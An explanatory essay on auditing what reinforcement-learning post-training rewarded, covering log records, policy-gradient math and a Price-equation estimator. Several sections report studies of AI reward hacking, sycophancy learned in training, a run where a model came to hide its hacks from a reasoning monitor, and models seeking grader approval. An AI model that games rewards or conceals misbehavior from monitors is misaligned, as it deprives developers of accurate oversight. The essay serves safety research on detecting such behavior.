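# Auditing which behaviors post-training reinforced, using off-policy estimation

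## How policy-gradient post-training works and what it records

To build a large language model, developers first pretrain a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns that network into a usable assistant or agent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning on example answers; preference fine-tuning, which often optimizes against a learned model of what people like; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and the training code makes the better-rated answers more probable.

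A post-training run changes a model in many ways at once, and its developers want to know which behaviors it rewarded. The scorer they chose rates whole answers, and each answer has a length, tone and phrasing as well as a result, so some behaviors become more common even though nobody meant to reward them. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces goblin metaphors to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. The most direct evidence of what was rewarded is the run's own data, which consists of the answers, their scores, and the numbers the training code computed from them. Interpreting this data requires a fairly exact understanding of a single training step.

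### The model as a policy

Reinforcement learning describes an agent that chooses actions in successive states. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, map text generation onto this scheme. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and each action simply appends its token to the state. A policy is the rule that gives every possible action a probability, which here means the model itself. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

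$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, one can treat either each token or the entire response as an action. Both views are in use, and the choice affects how credit is assigned. Some algorithms give each token its own share of credit, while others spread one number evenly over the response.

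A rollout is one response, or a whole episode of actions such as tool calls, that the training system samples from the policy. The reward is the number a scorer assigns to the rollout.

### One training step

*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical training loop. The current policy receives a batch of prompts and samples several responses to each. A verifier gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the weights, and the adjusted policy starts the next step. One run in the paper took 1,000 steps with 4,096 rollouts per batch, or about four million rollouts in total.

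The update uses the advantage rather than the raw reward. The advantage measures how much better an action or response does than the policy's average from the same point. If the model solves a problem every time, another success has an advantage of zero and gives no reason to change the policy. Suppose instead that the model answers a problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct response has an estimated advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25.

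Policy-gradient algorithms change the weights in the direction

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,u_t\Big], \qquad u_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage at token $t$, and the average runs over sampled rollouts. The gradient term $u_t$ is the direction in weight space that makes the sampled token more probable. A positive advantage moves the weights that way, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and the size of the advantage sets how hard the push is. Nothing in the formula represents the reason a response scored well. If the one correct answer out of four also opens with a compliment, then in an algorithm that gives the whole response a single advantage, the compliment gets the same positive multiplier as the decisive line of algebra.

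The reward of a given response does not depend on the weights, which only determine how often that response comes up. So the gradient of the average reward is a sum, over all possible responses, of the reward times the gradient of the response's probability. This sum has too many terms to compute. The logarithm comes from the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the sum into an average over responses sampled from the policy, and a batch of rollouts can estimate that average.

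A response the model never samples therefore contributes nothing to training. Clay and colleagues demonstrated this by training models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding them only when the full quotation appeared. Qwen2-7B started with about a 3.5 percent probability of producing it and learned the task after some 40 steps without progress. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 percent and never learned it. Partial credit for near misses can make such a task learnable, because it rewards intermediate responses that the model does sample. Since only sampled responses contribute, any behavior that the reward acted on directly must appear somewhere in the rollouts, where an auditor can look for it. However, a change learned on one kind of prompt can still spread to others through the shared weights.

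### Baselines, critics and the common algorithms

The baseline is a reference value, such as the 0.25 above, that the code subtracts from the reward before the update to reduce noise. If the rollouts come from exactly the policy being updated, this subtraction doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all possible actions always sum to one, which makes the baseline's contributions cancel. Real runs often use rollouts from a different policy, and even without that mismatch, the contributions don't fully cancel in a finite batch.

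A critic is a learned network, usually another copy of the language model, that predicts future reward from a partial response. Its predictions give each token its own baseline, so two tokens in the same response can receive very different advantages.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that usually has a critic and takes several gradient steps on each batch, commonly up to four according to Lambert. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses. PPO limits this drift by clipping, which sets a token's gradient to zero once the token's probability has moved past a set margin, typically 20 percent, in the direction its advantage favors.

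Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic and compares each response's reward with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. In its standard form, it then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which turns 0.75 and −0.25 in the example into about 1.73 and −0.58, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in the response. The division changes how much each prompt counts. By Sheng and colleagues' formula, a problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts has about five times the weight of one it solves half the time.

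Many runs also include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a frozen reference copy of the model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Lambert reports that many recent setups for training reasoning models omit the penalty.

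### Importance weights

We can also use rollouts from one policy to estimate how a different policy would perform, if we correct for the difference between the two. The logging policy is the one that generated the recorded rollouts, and the target policy is the one under study. The importance weight of a response is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy.

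Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The logging policy produced each half the time, and the target policy would produce A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. A has a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and B has a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, the plain average reward over the log is 0.5. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 = 0.8, which equals the target policy's expected reward and can be calculated without running that policy.

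### What an auditor needs from the logs

A training system computes all of these quantities but discards most of them. Sheng and colleagues note that standard practice is to discard rollouts after the update. The archive they kept shows that more ambitious uses require more data. Prompts and responses are enough to imitate the run, repeating its updates also requires the rewards, and importance weighting requires the probability of every sampled token.

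An audit also needs the applied weight, which is the number the training code multiplied a token's or response's gradient by, after baseline, normalization and clipping. Each question in the table below can be answered only if the record beside it was kept.

| Record | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Prompt, exactly as the model received it | Did responses with the behavior earn more than other responses to the same prompt? |
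| Full text of the response, as tokens | Which responses showed the behavior at all? |
| Sampler's log-probability of each token | How would a different policy have done on these prompts? |
| Raw reward and each of its components | Which part of the reward favored the behavior? |
| Applied weight | Did the updates push the behavior in the direction that the reward favored? |
| Identity of the checkpoint that wrote each token | Which version of the model showed the behavior, and when did that change? |

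The full text of prompts and responses is the most important record, because an auditor usually wants to study a behavior that nobody was counting during the run. Only the text lets the auditor compute a behavior score afterwards, which is a number, often 0 or 1, for how far a given prompt and response show the behavior. Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs*, the documentation for one training service, lists a summary of rewards and lengths for every trajectory, but by default full transcripts and reward breakdowns for only four groups of rollouts per iteration. The open-source library verl can trace everything, but it also lets users limit overhead by keeping a random sample of prompts at each step. With GRPO, it then keeps all the rollouts for each sampled prompt. This is a sensible compromise for an audit because it preserves comparisons within a prompt, though the sample may miss a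 rare behavior.

The saved prompt can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Coding agents often summarize or cut their history as an episode grows, and chat templates may strip earlier reasoning between turns. NVIDIA warns in its documentation that the tokens the model saw at a given call can then differ from the final prompt used in training. Converting decoded text back into tokens also does not always reproduce the originals. To avoid this mismatch, the pipeline described in the technical report *GLM-5* (2026) passes the exact token stream from the inference engine to the trainer.

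The rollouts that reach the trainer are also not a representative sample of what the model wrote. Thinking Machines' service drops groups in which every response earned the same reward. Prime Intellect's *Training*, the guide to another open framework, describes a default age limit of eight policy versions. The framework drops rollouts older than that, which affects long episodes most. The remaining rollouts are the right data for studying what the updates did, but they can give a misleading picture of how often the model showed a behavior. To measure that, an auditor would also want the discarded rollouts, marked as discarded.

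Log-probabilities can be recomputed only approximately from a saved checkpoint, because the engine that samples text and the engine that computes gradients differ in numerical precision and software, so identical weights yield slightly different probabilities. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) therefore stores the probability that generated each token, since recomputing it later may not give the same value. Small discrepancies compound over a response. In *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, Li (2025) shows that a 0.01 difference in log-probability at each of 100 tokens makes the response's importance weight wrong by a factor of about 2.7. Developers disagree on whether storing exact probabilities is practical. *GLM-5* calls tracking them computationally prohibitive when the sampling engine updates several times during one trajectory, while *Motif 3* (2026), another model's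 technical report, describes caching them. Li also distinguishes the rollout policy, which wrote the text, from the "old" policy, which is the reference point for clipping. In some configurations the trainer recomputes the old policy's probabilities, so a column of "old log-probabilities" may hold the wrong numbers for an importance weight.

An auditor needs each component of the reward as well as the total, because the total can hide a conflict. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer calls every reward function and adds up the results. If one function rewards long answers and another penalizes them, the sum may not vary with length, and an auditor with only the sum could not tell this from two functions that ignore length. Including a KL penalty in the stored reward causes a similar problem.

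The applied weight is the record most likely to be missing. To get it from the reward, the code subtracts a baseline, may divide by a standard deviation, may multiply by a capped importance ratio, and gives some tokens zero weight through clipping or masking. The weight also depends on how the code averages over tokens. In Lambert's worked example, two responses of four and seven tokens have the same advantage. Averaging within each response first gives every token in the shorter one a gradient of 0.25 and every token in the longer one 0.14, while averaging over all tokens together makes them equal. An auditor with the configuration and all the inputs could rebuild some of this, but clipping depends on the policy at each gradient step, so the same token may count on the first pass over a batch and be clipped on the third. Prime Intellect's framework logs the fraction of tokens that its loss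 masks, and its dashboard displays advantages and log-probabilities token by token. The fraction alone doesn't show whether the behavior occurred in the masked tokens.

Each batch used to come from a single policy. Many current systems replace the weights while responses are in progress, so a single trajectory may come from several policies, as *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes. *Li²SAO* (2026) therefore writes the importance ratio with a policy version for each token. A version number is of limited use if the weights weren't saved. Prime Intellect's framework saves no checkpoints by default, and if the user turns them on, it saves only the final one unless they also set an interval. The rollouts can still show how often a behavior appeared on the training prompts at each stage, but auditors can't test new prompts on a version without its weights.

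*PRM-agent-rl-artifacts*, a public collection of rollouts from GRPO training of agents, has one file per optimizer step and includes the decoded prompt, response and reward for each trajectory. An auditor can use these fields to score a behavior that nobody had in mind during the run, compare rewards within a prompt, and track the behavior's frequency from step to step. If a prompt's whole group is present, the auditor can also compute the GRPO advantages from the rewards. The fields do not include the sampler's probabilities, the separate parts of the reward, or whether each token was clipped.

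## Four things that "the run reinforced this behavior" can mean

Suppose an auditor has complete logs from a training run and suspects that the run reinforced flattery. That could mean that flattery raised the reward, that the training code gave flattering responses larger weights, that flattery became more common, or that the model would flatter less if the run had left out certain rollouts. These four quantities often agree, but any two can disagree, and measuring them takes different records.

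### One prompt, four kinds of response

A small example makes the differences easy to calculate. A model receives one prompt and can give four kinds of response: correct and flattering, correct and not flattering, wrong and flattering, or wrong and not flattering. The reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, whether or not it flatters the user. One update multiplies the probability of each correct response by 1.2 and that of each wrong response by 0.8.

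| Kind of response | Probability before | Reward | Multiplier | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering and correct | 0.30 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Flattering and wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Plain and correct | 0.20 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Plain and wrong | 0.40 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

Flattery rises from 40 to 44 percent, although the reward depends only on correctness. It rises because three-quarters of the flattering responses are correct, compared with one-third of the plain ones. If flattery had been equally common among correct and wrong responses, it would have stayed at 40 percent.

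Soubki, Tan and Cranmer called this effect trait hitchhiking and simulated a larger version of it in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026). They gave a simple policy 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each. A hidden quality set each response's chance of earning a reward, and a separate trait was correlated with that quality but did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

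### Defining the quantities

Let $s(x,y)$ be the behavior score, here 1 for a flattering response and 0 for a plain one. Let $r$ be the reward and $w$ the applied weight.

The reward effect is how much showing the behavior changes the reward, under a stated comparison. One comparison is between the flattering and plain responses that the model happened to write:

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s=1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid s=0] = 0.75 - 0.33 = 0.42$$

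Another comparison removes the flattery from a single response and leaves the rest as it was. The reward doesn't change, so the effect is zero. Both numbers are correct, but someone who hears only that "flattery had a reward effect of 0.42" may well assume that the scorer rewarded compliments.

Applied credit is the covariance between the behavior score and the applied weight:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s, w) = \mathbb{E}[s\,w] - \mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[w]$$

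If the baseline is the average reward of 0.5, correct responses have a weight of 0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. The average weight is zero, so the applied credit is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.10. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.5 here, so it would double the applied credit to 0.20. The size of the applied credit therefore means little without the algorithm's settings, though its sign is easier to interpret. If a critic gives each token its own weight, the auditor also has to choose whether to score tokens individually or combine their weights across a response.

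Frequency change is the difference in how often two checkpoints show the behavior on the same set of prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[s] = 0.44 - 0.40 = 0.04$$

It also equals the covariance between the behavior score and the probability multipliers in the table, which makes it possible to study the change one update at a time.

The training contribution of a set of rollouts is the final model's rate of the behavior minus the rate it would have had if the run had left those rollouts out. The most direct way to measure it is to train again without them. In the example, suppose that omitting one kind of response sets its multiplier to 1, and that all the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. Without the flattering, correct responses, flattery would end at 40.4 percent instead of 44, so those responses contributed 3.6 percentage points. Without the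 plain, wrong responses, it would end at 40.7 percent, so they contributed 3.3 points. They did so even though they contain no flattery, because the probability they lost in training went to all the other responses, including flattering ones.

### How the quantities come apart

In the example, adding a compliment to a response has no reward effect, but flattering responses still have positive applied credit. A behavior can also have a positive reward effect and no applied credit. If a scorer adds a bonus of 0.1 for flattery and a model flatters in every response to a prompt, all the responses receive the bonus and subtracting the baseline removes it.

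A reward effect also doesn't determine how much the behavior's frequency will change. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in the prompt. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the suggestion was right. They measured sycophancy by swapping one wrong suggestion for another in each of 512 questions and checking whether the answer changed. When the training suggestions were right 75 or 90 percent of the time, two of three runs ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. At 50 percent, one of three did. At 10 and 25 percent, and with no suggestions at all, the measured effect stayed near zero.

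Unlike in the flattery example, following suggestions did help the model earn reward during training. The scorer gave no reward for agreement itself, but with four options, copying a suggestion that is right 75 percent of the time is far better than guessing. This was equally true in all three runs at a given setting, yet the runs did not all end up following suggestions to the same degree.

A behavior can even become less frequent when its effect on reward is positive. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyzes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and derives conditions under which a correct strategy loses probability because it is less general than the alternatives. The strategy has a positive effect on reward compared with a wrong answer, but it does worse than strategies that work on more problems, and all of them share a fixed total probability.

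Applied credit and frequency change can disagree because other forces also act on the weights. If GRPO's loss includes a KL penalty, flattery can have positive applied credit while the penalty pulls the model back toward a reference copy that flatters less. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives evidence from training that does not use policy gradients, in which some methods score a model's responses for consistency and select among them. In most cases, the share of misaligned responses varied by less than 10 percentage points across scores, so selecting by score could do little to change that share. Misalignment changed anyway, and training with no selection changed it as much or more. The paper attributes the effect to a shift in the training text that came from the labeling process. An auditor of any run could similarly see a behavior become more common and wrongly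 assume that the scores were responsible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses this problem with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the different training pressures that make a trait more common.

Training contribution can differ from the other three quantities for several reasons:

- Many rollouts may teach the same thing. If a thousand nearly identical responses each earned a bonus for flattery, the reward effect is large, but leaving out any one of them would barely change the final model.
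- Rollouts can affect a behavior they never show. In a batch of coding problems where no response flatters anyone, the behavior score is always zero, and so is the applied credit. Training on that batch may still change how much the model flatters elsewhere, through the shared weights. Soubki and colleagues cite research on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad behavior produces broader misbehavior outside the training task.
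- Contributions can cancel. Change the starting probabilities in the example to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, in the order of the table. Flattery then stays at exactly 40 percent after the update. Without the flattering and correct responses it would have fallen to 37.5 percent, so they contributed 2.5 points to a total change of zero.

### The argument for auditing from logs

The case for using a run's own records to find out what it reinforced has five premises:

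1. The auditor can label the behavior, so that the score is high when a response shows it and low when it doesn't.
2. The logs hold the true probability with which the model sampled each response.
3. The data cover the alternatives, including similar responses without the behavior.
4. The recorded reward is the one that the training code applied.
5. The chosen quantity answers the auditor's question.

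If all five conditions hold, the auditor can estimate which behaviors the run reinforced, in a stated sense of "reinforced", without repeating the run. Not every audit needs all five. Calculating applied credit takes only labels and applied weights, so errors in the sampling probabilities don't affect it, but they do matter when the auditor needs importance weights.

Coverage matters most for reward effects. If the model in the example had never written a correct response without flattery, its logs would contain no evidence of the reward for such a response. The effects of flattery and correctness on reward would be hard to separate, and more rollouts of the same kinds wouldn't help.

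### Can the auditor label the behavior?

Imperfect labels can still give the estimate the right sign, depending on the pattern of errors. Suppose a classifier misses a random half of all flattery and never flags a plain response. The applied credit in the example falls from 0.10 to 0.05 but stays positive. Now suppose it catches all the flattery in wrong responses but only a third of it in correct ones, perhaps because compliments are subtler there. The estimate becomes 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0, so flattery appears to have received no credit. If the classifier caught even less of the flattery in correct responses, the estimate would be negative.

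Errors can also change during a run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of hacks fell by 61 percent, while the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

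An auditor who labeled hacking by looking for mentions of it in the model's reasoning would have misread this run. Such a label could catch 88.8 percent of the hacks at the start but only 63.6 percent at the end, so the labeled rate would have fallen by about 28 percent even if the true rate had stayed constant. The true rate probably rose. The model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports a 26 percent increase in solution characteristics associated with hacking. The solutions were therefore a better source of labels than the reasoning, although these characteristics don't prove that a solution is a hack.

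The run was small and not part of any production model's training. But there is good reason to think the penalty caused the change, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scorer could not see the reasoning. The case is also relevant to the premise about recorded rewards, since someone who knew only the intended reward would not have known that the actual reward penalized the reasoning.

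*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of the problem. Developers sometimes penalize whatever behavior automated monitors flag as bad. This can reinforce misbehavior that the monitors miss, so a monitor that worked early in training may catch almost none of the misbehavior later on. Reusing the labels that helped set the reward is therefore risky in an audit. A classifier that was not used in training is safer, though it may have the same blind spots if it resembles the original monitor. A sensible check is to have people label a sample of responses from early, middle and late in the run, and to compare the classifier's error rates between high- and low-reward responses at each stage.

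### Different motives behind the same outputs

Even perfect labels for flattery wouldn't explain why the model flatters. The behavioral selection model is an account of how training shapes a model's motives. It attributes the model's decisions to cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that influence its actions in particular contexts. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the actions it produces cause training to strengthen it. A motive is a pattern that favors actions expected to bring about a particular result.

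A coding agent's reward might combine the number of tests passed with a score from a reward model. One version of the agent might pursue reward for its own sake. Another might have a long-term goal and seek high reward only because that makes its deployment more likely. A third might have several narrower drives, such as passing tests and writing what the reward model scores highly. If all three find the actions with the highest reward, they behave identically in training, so reinforcement learning does not favor one over another, but they could behave very differently after deployment. The agent's motives also depend on pretraining, which makes some more likely than others from the start, and a capable model might revise its goals by reflecting on them.

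This limits what an audit of outputs can show. Suppose one model flatters because it habitually matches the user's warmth, and another because graders tend to like compliments. If both give the four kinds of response the probabilities in the table, their logs will differ only by chance, and so will the reward effect, applied credit and frequency change calculated from those logs. Written reasoning might reveal a difference, but the Google run gives reason not to rely on it.

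For many purposes, the motive doesn't matter. For example, a developer who wants less flattery in ordinary conversations can find out whether the run increased it and change the reward. The motive becomes important when someone wants to predict behavior in situations the training prompts didn't cover.

An auditor who needs to know about motives can examine the model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it. Text logs don't contain such signals, but an auditor with a saved checkpoint can run the recorded responses through the model again and score its internal activity. Soubki and colleagues did something similar for 15 internal features of a small model during training on math problems. Features that were positively correlated with reward at the start generally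 grew stronger, and negatively correlated ones generally grew weaker.

The internal representation of a motive can change during training, so the same measurement may no longer mean the same thing. Soubki and colleagues avoided this by freezing the layers they measured, though they concede that this may be impractical in realistic runs. A signal that accompanies hacking also isn't enough to explain it, because several motives could produce the same signal.

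An auditor can also look for situations in which the motives lead to different actions. For example, if a user enjoys compliments but the model has learned that its grader dislikes them, the two flattering models above should behave differently. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a test that Apollo Research and OpenAI built on this principle. The researchers took checkpoints from different stages of reinforcement learning and used synthetic documents to teach each one what its grader liked and what some other authority, such as the user or the law, liked. They then tracked whose preferences the model followed. vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the same effect, which suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a model that seeks its grader's approval. The test requires saved weights and new experiments, so it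 can supplement an audit of the logs but can't be done from the logs alone.

Attempts to change a model's motives during training face the same uncertainty. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) discusses inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits or requests a reward hack so that the behavior counts as following instructions. This is meant to make training strengthen instruction-following rather than a general desire for reward. Puria argues that nobody can yet predict whether it will work. The run might instead strengthen reward-seeking and tie it to features of the training environment, and the two outcomes could look identical on the training prompts.

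## Measuring how each update changed a behavior's frequency

The simplest way to measure a frequency change is to sample responses from two checkpoints and compare how often they show the behavior. But if flattery rose by 20 percentage points over a thousand updates, this comparison wouldn't show which updates raised it, or through which responses. An equation that George Price published in evolutionary biology in 1970 breaks the change down by update and response. Soubki and colleagues derived it for post-training and tested an estimator based on it.

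### The Price equation for two checkpoints

Let $\pi_t$ be the policy before an update and $\pi_{t+1}$ the policy after it, and keep the mix of prompts fixed. The average behavior score before the update is $T_t = \mathbb{E}_t[s_t]$, where the average runs over the prompts and the responses that $\pi_t$ generates. The score has a subscript because some scores depend on the model as well as on the text. The importance weight of a response is its probability after the update divided by its probability before:

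$$\omega(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

The multiplier in the flattery table is $\omega$, which measures how the update changed the response's probability. It differs from the applied weight $w$, which is an input to the update.

The change in the average score is then

$$\begin{aligned}
T_{t+1} - T_t &= \mathbb{E}_{t+1}[s_{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}_t[s_t] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_t[\omega\, s_{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}_t[s_t] \\
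&= \mathbb{E}_t[\omega\, s_t] - \mathbb{E}_t[s_t] + \mathbb{E}_t[\omega\, \Delta s] \\
&= \mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega, s_t) + \mathbb{E}_t[\omega\, \Delta s]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line defines the change. The second rewrites the average over the later model's responses as a weighted average over the earlier model's, which requires that the earlier model could have produced any response the later one can. The third splits the later score into the earlier score plus its change, $\Delta s = s_{t+1} - s_t$. In the last line, the first two terms form a covariance because the weights average exactly 1 (the later model's probabilities sum to one), so $\mathbb{E}_t[s_t]$ equals $\mathbb{E}_t[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}_t[s_t]$.

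The covariance is called selection, and the remaining term is called transmission. *The Price equation program* (Frank, 2018) describes selection as the change in frequencies with values held constant, and transmission as the change in values with frequencies held constant.

In the flattery example, the weighted average score is 0.30 × 1.2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.44. The average score is 0.40 and the average weight is 1, so the covariance is 0.44 − 0.40 × 1 = 0.04, which matches the rise from 40 to 44 percent.

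Transmission is zero in that example because a response is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. The same is true of any behavior scored by applying a fixed rule to the text. The rule has to stay fixed because an unchanged response can get a new score if an auditor replaces the classifier halfway through or lets the model in training grade its own answers.

Scores for internal features depend on the model's weights. Suppose the score is how strongly a response activates the direction that represents a concept in the network. After an update, the same text may activate that direction more or less strongly, or the network may represent the concept along a different direction. The average score can then change even if the model writes the same responses as before.

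### Estimating the covariance

A language model has far too many possible responses to add up, so Soubki and colleagues estimate the covariance from a sample:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and sample responses to them from the earlier checkpoint.
2. Score each response for the behavior.
3. Run the exact tokens of each response through both checkpoints and add up their log-probabilities. The importance weight is the exponential of the later total minus the earlier one.
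4. Compute the covariance of the weights and scores over the $n$ responses, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \omega_i s_i - \bar{\omega}\,\bar{s}$, where the bars mark sample averages.
5. Repeat this with new responses for the next pair of checkpoints, and add up the covariances to get the change over any part of the run.

The formula uses the sample's actual average weight because the weights in a finite sample rarely average exactly 1. The experiments sampled at a temperature of 1 and did not exclude unlikely tokens, so the probabilities in step 3 were the ones used to generate the text.

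Skipping step 1 and using the logged training rollouts instead could make the covariance overstate the change. The update acted on those responses, so their probabilities will tend to have moved further than those of similar responses that the model didn't sample. Soubki and colleagues draw new responses, so their method needs the weights of both checkpoints, which many runs don't save.

In return, the method is much more precise than measuring the frequency twice. In the flattery example, with samples of 1,024 responses, comparing separate samples from the two checkpoints gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points for a change of only 4 points. The covariance has a standard error of about 0.3 points because it compares the checkpoints on the same responses. But the errors accumulate over a run. After 100 such updates, the sum would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, so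 an auditor who only wants the total change might as well compare the first and last checkpoints directly.

### Results on simulated and real models

Soubki and colleagues began with the simulated policy described earlier, whose 512 prompts and 16 possible responses make 8,192 combinations, few enough to calculate every term exactly. All responses to a prompt were equally likely at the start. Each update used 64 prompts with eight sampled responses each, without clipping or a KL penalty. The summed covariances matched the actual level of the trait throughout, as they must when no term is estimated from samples.

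In the simulation, the estimated total change after 2,000 updates was within 0.0052 of the true value when there were at least 64 responses per update, but the error was as large as 0.0244 with smaller samples.

The next test used the small model that learned to follow hints suggesting answers to arithmetic questions. There were 18 runs, three for each of five levels of hint accuracy and three without hints. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question. To measure the hints' influence, the researchers calculated how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong option. This measure is 0 if hints have no influence and 1 if the model always copies them.

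Because the measure is a difference between two frequencies, its estimated change is a difference between two covariances, each computed from 1,024 responses per update. Every five updates, the researchers also measured the influence directly on separate samples. Averaged over the three runs in each condition, the final estimate was within 0.016 of the measured change. This error is small, given that some runs ended with the model following almost every wrong hint. The estimates show that runs with the same hint accuracy developed differently, but not why.

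The third experiment tracked internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 updates on grade-school math problems. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler components. From its 32,768 features, the researchers chose the five with the strongest positive correlation with correct answers, the five with the strongest negative correlation, and five with almost none. A response's score for a feature was that feature's highest activation at any token. Training changed only the layers above the one where the features were measured, so transmission was zero. Across the ten features that correlated with reward, the estimated and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98, with a slope of 1.02.

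Most of the change in these features happened in the first three to five updates, although the share of correct training answers kept rising, from 16 percent in the first three batches to 63 percent in the last three. A feature's correlation with reward at the start therefore predicted fairly well which way it would move, but poorly what it would do for the rest of the run.

### When the features themselves change

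Soubki and colleagues then repeated the experiment with training in all layers, so that transmission could occur. Transmission was on average 55 percent as large as the observed change for the five positively correlated features, but only 2 percent as large for the five negatively correlated ones. The setup was the same for both groups, so an auditor can't assume in advance that transmission is small.

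Over the first three updates, one feature's average activation fell by about 0.05 to 0.06 in each of the three runs, even though the model wrote more responses of a kind that had strongly activated it. Selection was about +0.10 because of these extra responses, and transmission was about −0.15 because the updated network activated the feature less on the same text. Someone who saw only the decline might wrongly conclude that training had made such responses rarer.

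The estimator degrades quickly as checkpoints get further apart. For adjacent checkpoints, the 512 sampled responses had an effective sample size of 369 to 485, meaning they were about as informative as that many equally weighted responses. This experiment compared checkpoints three updates apart, and the effective sample size for the first interval was 6 to 12. In one run, the weights averaged 0.26 instead of the expected 1. Responses that made up most of the later model's output were evidently missing from the sample or too rare in it.

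To compensate, the researchers divided by the sum of the weights. The estimated totals still matched the direct measurements well, with a correlation above 0.99 over all intervals. That figure depends heavily on the large changes in the first interval, and the correlation was 0.90 when that interval was excluded. The researchers also drew new responses from the later checkpoint and ran them through both versions of the network, which measures selection and transmission without importance weights. For the feature above, this confirmed both signs in all three runs. For one of the control features, however, the weighted estimate of selection had the wrong sign in one run. It was +0.009, while the direct measurement was −0.042, with a 95 percent interval from −0.065 to −0.018.

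An auditor should therefore check the effective sample size before trusting a breakdown. It is likely to be too small if the run saved its weights only every hundred updates, in which case it may be better to sample from both checkpoints and compare the samples directly.

### What the accounting leaves out

The Price equation holds for any two policies that satisfy the support condition, even if the rewards were random or a bug reversed the gradient. When summed covariances agree with direct measurements, that is good evidence that the sample was large enough and that the probabilities and scores were computed correctly, but it is no evidence that the reward caused the change. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast future ones, since it needs the later checkpoint.

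Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes a similar point about learning algorithms in general, calling the Price equation a notational description of change. Its weights always describe how frequencies changed, but they need not match relative performance if a constraint also acts on the frequencies. Clipping and KL penalties are such constraints. An importance weight of 1.2 reflects everything that affected the response's probability in that update, including changes the model learned from other prompts.

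Reading the covariance as causal requires an assumption about how the weights relate to reinforcement. An earlier application to behavior, *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023), models how reinforcement changes an individual's behavior, as in a conditioning experiment. It sets the weight of each past behavior in proportion to the reinforcement associated with it, so the covariance is the change due to reinforcement by construction. Soubki and colleagues instead measure the weights as ratios of probabilities. Because this involves no assumption about what caused the change, the weights are accurate whatever the cause but can't be used to identify it.

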